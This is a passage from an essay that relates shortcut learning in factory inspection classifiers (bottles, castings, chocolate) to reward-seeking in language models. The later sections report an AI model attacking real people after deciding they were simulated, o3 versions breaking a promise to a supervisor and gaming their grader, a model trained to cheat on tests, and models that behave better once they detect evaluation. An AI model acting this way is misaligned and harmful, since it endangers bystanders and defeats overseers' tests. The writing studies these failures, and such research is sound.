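| Wafers, usual heatmap, blurring instead of deleting | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| MVTec AD, usual heatmap | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.770 |
| MVTec AD, RISE | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, Grad-CAM ranked pixels no better than random order. RISE found pixels that the networks depended on, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps would not have shown an engineer which ones they were. On MVTec AD, Grad-CAM did better than RISE for both convolutional networks.

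The ranking of the heatmaps also depends on how the test removes a pixel. Setting it to zero erases a failed chip from a wafer map, while blurring may leave enough of a cluster for the network to recognise. ViT-Tiny's heatmap was the best of the three usual ones with zeroing and the worst with blurring. A heatmap method that was reliable in the literature may therefore fail on a new product. Comparing it with removing pixels in random order on the plant's own images is quick, and would have caught the failure on the wafers.

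A heatmap that covers the defect can still mislead. On MVTec AD, ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped the true defects more than those of any other network in the study, so they would have been the most reassuring to someone checking for shortcuts by eye. Yet they had the worst deletion score of the usual heatmaps, which means they were poor at ranking the pixels that the network relied on.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can fail to reveal a shortcut. If a model relies on an ink line beside a crack, the heatmap will highlight roughly the right area, and the model will appear to be detecting the crack. If it relies on the texture that a phone camera leaves across the whole image, the heatmap has no specific location to highlight. Detecting that shortcut would require something like the frequency method that exposed the flaw in D2Neighbors.

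### When nobody has named the cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For comparison, they also trained networks that used none of these cues. They examined three types of explanation. Four heatmap methods, which didn't include Grad-CAM, marked important pixels. A concept test measured how strongly the output responded to a feature the user names, much like the last step of SPACE. The third type listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

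When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, the heatmaps and the concept test could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur. To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers compared the explanations that affected and unaffected networks gave for images without the cue. None of the methods could conclusively tell the networks apart. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

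This simulation is harsher than some factory situations. In the casting project, the images of defective parts contained signs of the mould, so the cue was available to anyone who explained those images. SPACE also finds concepts without needing someone to name them first, although the researchers needed a specialist to interpret what it found. A camera's texture is more like the blurred background, which the methods handled poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

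*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on models with an unknown cue, and argues more hopefully that some may be effective.

### Asking people to judge

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each saw the output of a dog-breed classifier, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible cues but not the other. Without the warning, no type of explanation helped people recognise the faulty classifiers. With the warning, only the concept test helped, and only when the cue was visible. A plant that shows heatmaps to its inspectors and asks whether anything looks odd should therefore not take "no" as evidence that the model is sound.

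Highlights can also affect how well people inspect the product. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Thirty people from a university's pool of volunteers looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of them was faulty. Before each picture, they read the verdict of a supposed AI system, which the researchers had in fact written themselves. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the area that had supposedly led the AI to report a fault. These are the error rates from the second of two experiments, in which every fault was a hard-to-see fracture:

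| Situation | Errors, verdict only | Errors, verdict and box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reports a fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI reports a fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses a fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI reports a fault in good chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| AI passes good chocolate, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The second row is the closest to a shortcut because the AI reaches the right verdict but points to the wrong place. People saw an intact bar in the box and overruled the correct verdict more than half the time. Eye tracking helps explain why. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. The same pattern appeared, but less strongly, in the first experiment,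 which used easier faults.

Müller and colleagues measured how well people judge chocolate, not how well they notice that a model relies on a cue. They replaced a participant who had misunderstood the task and evaluated the AI instead of the chocolate. The volunteers also weren't trained inspectors. Still, the result suggests that when a heatmap shows the wrong region, people may reject the model's correct verdict on that part and let the fault through, rather than distrust the model as a whole.

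### Searching for the cue by machine

Software can also look for patterns across thousands of heatmaps, more than a person would have time to compare. Delzer and Bender tested such a method, along with five ways to repair the model, under conditions similar to those of a small factory project. They used images of tissue, ovarian follicles, celebrities' faces and artificial squares, but no industrial images. Most versions of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each group that went against the cue.

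Ordinary validation did not reveal the shortcut here. One tissue classifier scored 99.0% accuracy in validation but 55.3% on a large balanced test set, and only 9.2% on the worst of the four combinations of class and cue.

The search method, SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps so that each group should correspond to one of the model's strategies. It gave usable results for five of the nine dataset versions. In the version where the cue was the strength of a watermark on the faces, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare combinations belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on a plot, after much trial and error over which layer of the network to use. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results.

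Repair worked better when the true cue labels were supplied. A method that uses explanations did best on eight of the nine versions. This fits what Adebayo and colleagues found, since most of these methods start from a cue that someone has already identified.

The exception is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which needs no cue labels. On six versions, it gave the highest average accuracy across the four combinations. A generative model alters each image just enough to flip the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then decides whether the true class has also changed. If the generative model brightened only the background and the prediction changed, the classifier was using the background. The altered image goes into the training set with its original label. On the artificial squares, where background brightness was the cue, this raised the average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%.

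The share of altered images whose true class changed can also serve as a test before installation, and it doesn't require anyone to name a cue. But in these experiments, the teacher that judged the images was a second network trained on balanced data. A plant with a biased dataset wouldn't have such a network, so a human expert would have to judge the images instead. The method brought no improvement on one version of the tissue images, and the researchers couldn't tell why because they couldn't judge whether the altered cells looked right.

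Last-layer retraining raised the score on the same squares only to 52.1%. Delzer and Bender had to reuse eight training images per combination, and the network already classified all of them correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. An engineer who uses retraining to test whether a model still has the intended ability needs fresh images, because a failure after retraining on reused ones is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

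Having only a few counterexamples also makes it hard to check whether a repair has worked. By the formula above, a model that gets two out of two right could still have a true error rate of 78%. Delzer and Bender used such pairs to choose among many settings, and often picked one that did worse on the large test set than another they had tried.

| Test | What it needs | Cost | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
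| Counting labels | A record for every image | Very low | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Grouped split | Lot, unit or camera numbers | One more training run | Cues that accompany the defect in every group |
| Training on the cue alone | A suspected cue that can be isolated | A few training runs | Whether the real model uses the cue |
| Counterexample set | A suspected cue, and parts or images to alter | About 10 parts to expose a strong shortcut, 300 to bound the miss rate at 1% | Every other cue |
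| Heatmaps | Access to the model, and a comparison with random order | Low for Grad-CAM, thousands of model runs per image for RISE | Cues next to the defect or spread over the image |
| People judging heatmaps | Reviewers who know what to look for | Staff time | Cues that nobody has warned them about |
| Grouping heatmaps | Many images and much manual tuning | High | Complex cues and rare combinations |
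| Altered images with a teacher | A generative model and an expert | Highest | Changes that the expert can't judge |

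## What inspection cases add to the laboratory examples

Most of those tests depend on someone suspecting the right cue. Alignment researchers rarely have this problem because they usually build the environment themselves and decide which features to separate. The table compares their trained agents, such as the one in CoinRun, with the inspection models.

| | Laboratory agents | Inspection models |
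| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the correlation | The design of the game or experiment | The way people made or photographed the parts |
| Rival rule known beforehand | Usually | Rarely |
| How the fault came to light | Researchers moved an object and watched | A specialist, an analysis tool or a second batch |
| Cost of a counterexample | Almost nothing | A suitable part and a new photograph |
| Checking the true answer | The game records it | Possible, but sometimes slow or destructive |

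### Correlations that nobody planned

Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the share of training levels that put the cheese away from the corner of the maze, and found that the mouse needed about 10% of them to learn to seek the cheese. Their experiments can't measure that share in real training data. In industrial projects, the share was zero for the original shampoo bottles and apparently for the castings, though neither team intended this.

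In industrial inspection, the conditions that researchers set up in games also arise by accident. It is unknown how often this happens, because teams published these cases after finding something wrong. The proof that a network would follow the camera also came from a later dataset, in which the researchers themselves assigned the phones to the manufacturers, making the experiment about as artificial as moving the coin.

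The factory cases also show how hard it can be to list the rival rules a model might have learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" were easy to think of and visible on the screen. The bottle team knew that the camera was the cue but couldn't establish what in the photographs identified it. Nobody has identified the cue in the mending plates.

A wrong verdict is also less conspicuous than a wrong action. Anyone watching a CoinRun agent ignore the coin can see that something is odd. A classifier that relies on the phone gives the same kind of answer as one that reads the printing, and each of its errors looks like an ordinary mistake. The casting classifier made no errors on its test set, so there were none to examine. High training scores are also normal in the laboratory examples, where they are the starting point of an experiment, while at Faurecia the client required 97% accuracy.

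The laboratory's clearest advantage is that it can generate counterexamples by computer. Moving the coin in 2% of 100,000 levels takes 2,000 generated levels. The casting project had 280 images. Assuming it needed the same 10% share as the mouse, which is only a guess, someone would have to find about 28 castings that broke the link between mould and defect, including some pinholed parts from the "good" mould. If that mould rarely produces pinholes, the plant must wait for them or drill holes that may not look like real pinholes.

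On the other hand, whether a casting has a pinhole doesn't depend on the model's output. Inspectors make mistakes, as they did with the pharmaceutical vials, but a plant can cut a casting open and look. Many of the tasks that people give to language models have no such independent check.

### What a single verdict leaves out

An inspection model only labels one image at a time, so the factory cases involve no sequences of actions, no plans and no consequences that a system selected.

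In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

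Nothing in the inspection literature resembles this. When a classifier passes a cracked part, that decision is its only output about whether the part is cracked, and it does not determine which driver will depend on the part.

### A balanced test for a language model

Some of the method carries over to language models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where an automated grader scores each attempt. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model behave identically.

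Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this problem to CoinRun and to the classifier that detected the hospital instead of pneumonia. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use "reward-seeking" for the tendency of a model to represent its grader and base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they put the grader in conflict with somebody else:

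1. **Pick a choice with no right answer.** In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. **Write two sets of documents.** In one set, invented articles, memos and transcripts describe a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other set reverses the preferences.
3. **Train two copies of the model.** Each copy trains on one set, about 20 million tokens of text, and so acquires one pair of beliefs.
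4. **Compare their code.** The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions.

With f for comprehensions, G for the grader and D for the opposing party, the measure is

gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers loops) − rate of f (G prefers loops, D prefers f)

Three idealised models show why both copies are necessary:

| Model | Comprehensions, first copy | Comprehensions, second copy | Gap |
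| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows the users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Always writes comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Reversing the preferences distinguishes a model that follows the grader from one that follows the users, because the two would behave differently. The balanced photographs separated the effect of the phone from that of the printing in the same way.

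The researchers first tried changing the model's belief about one party at a time, but this failed because, as in the inspection cases, two explanations fitted the same behaviour. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law and switched to comprehensions, as a model trying to comply with European law would also have done.

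#### What they found

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour trended upward over training. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

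They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards task completion and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
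| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A test that happened to reward honesty would have made this version look trustworthy.

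To check that the measure tracks a model's actual goal, the researchers trained three more models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

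These checks make the o3 result fairly convincing for the versions and tasks the researchers tested. Those versions had no safety training, so the result is little evidence about the o3 that the public used. The method also has weaknesses that the bottle test lacks. A phone is physically present in a photograph, but a model may not take on the intended belief. If the model fails to recall the documents during a task, its gap will be near zero whatever its goal, and the researchers found low recall in some environments. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

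Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

### A model that can suspect a test

Højmark and colleagues trained new copies of the model rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, although a prompt would have taken far fewer resources. They did so partly because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the leadership.

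An inspection model can't look for signs that it is being tested and change its behavior in response. It may behave differently in a test because the test photographs were taken at a workbench, but an engineer can remove that difference by photographing parts on the production line.

Current language models do look for signs that they are being evaluated. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

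That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing this, with internal readings linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

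A small experiment suggests how much telling a model that it is being tested might change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

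If the effect is real, it undermines the arithmetic behind counterexample sets. If 300 trials with the line included produced 21 cases of cheating, the 95% upper bound on the cheating rate would be about 10%, far below the 34% without the line. Running 3,000 trials would only give a more precise estimate of the rate with the line included.

Suspecting a simulation doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 cited the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

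### When varied training data may not help

Photographing both manufacturers' bottles with every phone eliminated the phone shortcut. A network that sorted by phone would then have been wrong on half of the training images, so training corrected it. By contrast, a reward-seeking model scores as well as a model that does what the developers want when the grader is right, and better when the grader is wrong. It scores worse only when it misjudges what the grader will reward, and Højmark and colleagues note that further training usually reduces such errors. They conclude that widening the training data, the standard remedy when a model follows a proxy, may not work against reward-seeking.

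More diverse training might even make things worse. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 successful episodes, all in one environment. A habit that works only there could be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If the same episodes were spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit could be reinforced at most 100 times, but the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards could still be reinforced in all 10,000. Doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two the model learns.

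The bottle and reinforcement learning cases are therefore more alike than they seem. In both, varied training data weakens rules that work on only part of the data. For the bottles, the printing was the main remaining feature that predicted the label across all five phones. In reinforcement learning, both the intended behaviour and reward-seeking survive this variety.

There is still little direct evidence. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model and an explicit hypothesis. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on small language models in which a trait that had no effect on reward, but tended to accompany actions that earned it, became more common during training. Traits that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, just as a lamp that never changes can't become a cue. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of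 RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether variety favours reward-seeking in large models.

### Whether the analogy misleads

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to discussing bottle classifiers and language models together. The bottle classifier failed because its dataset was badly collected, and a better dataset fixed the problem. Describing that as a wrong objective makes an ordinary data problem sound like evidence about dangerous AI. The comparison can also wrongly suggest that careful data collection would fix a reward-seeking agent. And if the interesting failures involve planning and awareness of tests, a classifier that has neither seems a poor place to study them.

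The inspection cases give no reason to think that a language model will scheme, and no estimate of how often one will pursue the wrong objective. The remedies used in inspection also don't transfer safely to language models.

The reasoning about tests doesn't depend on planning or awareness. A score can't distinguish between two rules that agree on every test item, whether the system is a classifier with one output or an agent that acts for days. The late version of o3 behaved honestly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but this didn't show what it would do if it believed otherwise. Similarly, the casting classifier's perfect score didn't show what it would do with pinholed parts from the "good" mould. Finding out in either case requires a situation in which the two rules disagree. The factory cases are useful because the people involved had good scores and didn't know that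 their tests lacked such a situation.

Inspection researchers could in turn borrow a step from Højmark and colleagues, who tried their measure on models whose target they already knew before relying on it elsewhere. The biased bottle networks would serve the same purpose in a factory setting, because their shortcut is known but invisible in the photographs. A heatmap method or concept search that failed to flag those networks would give little reassurance about a classifier of castings or welds.
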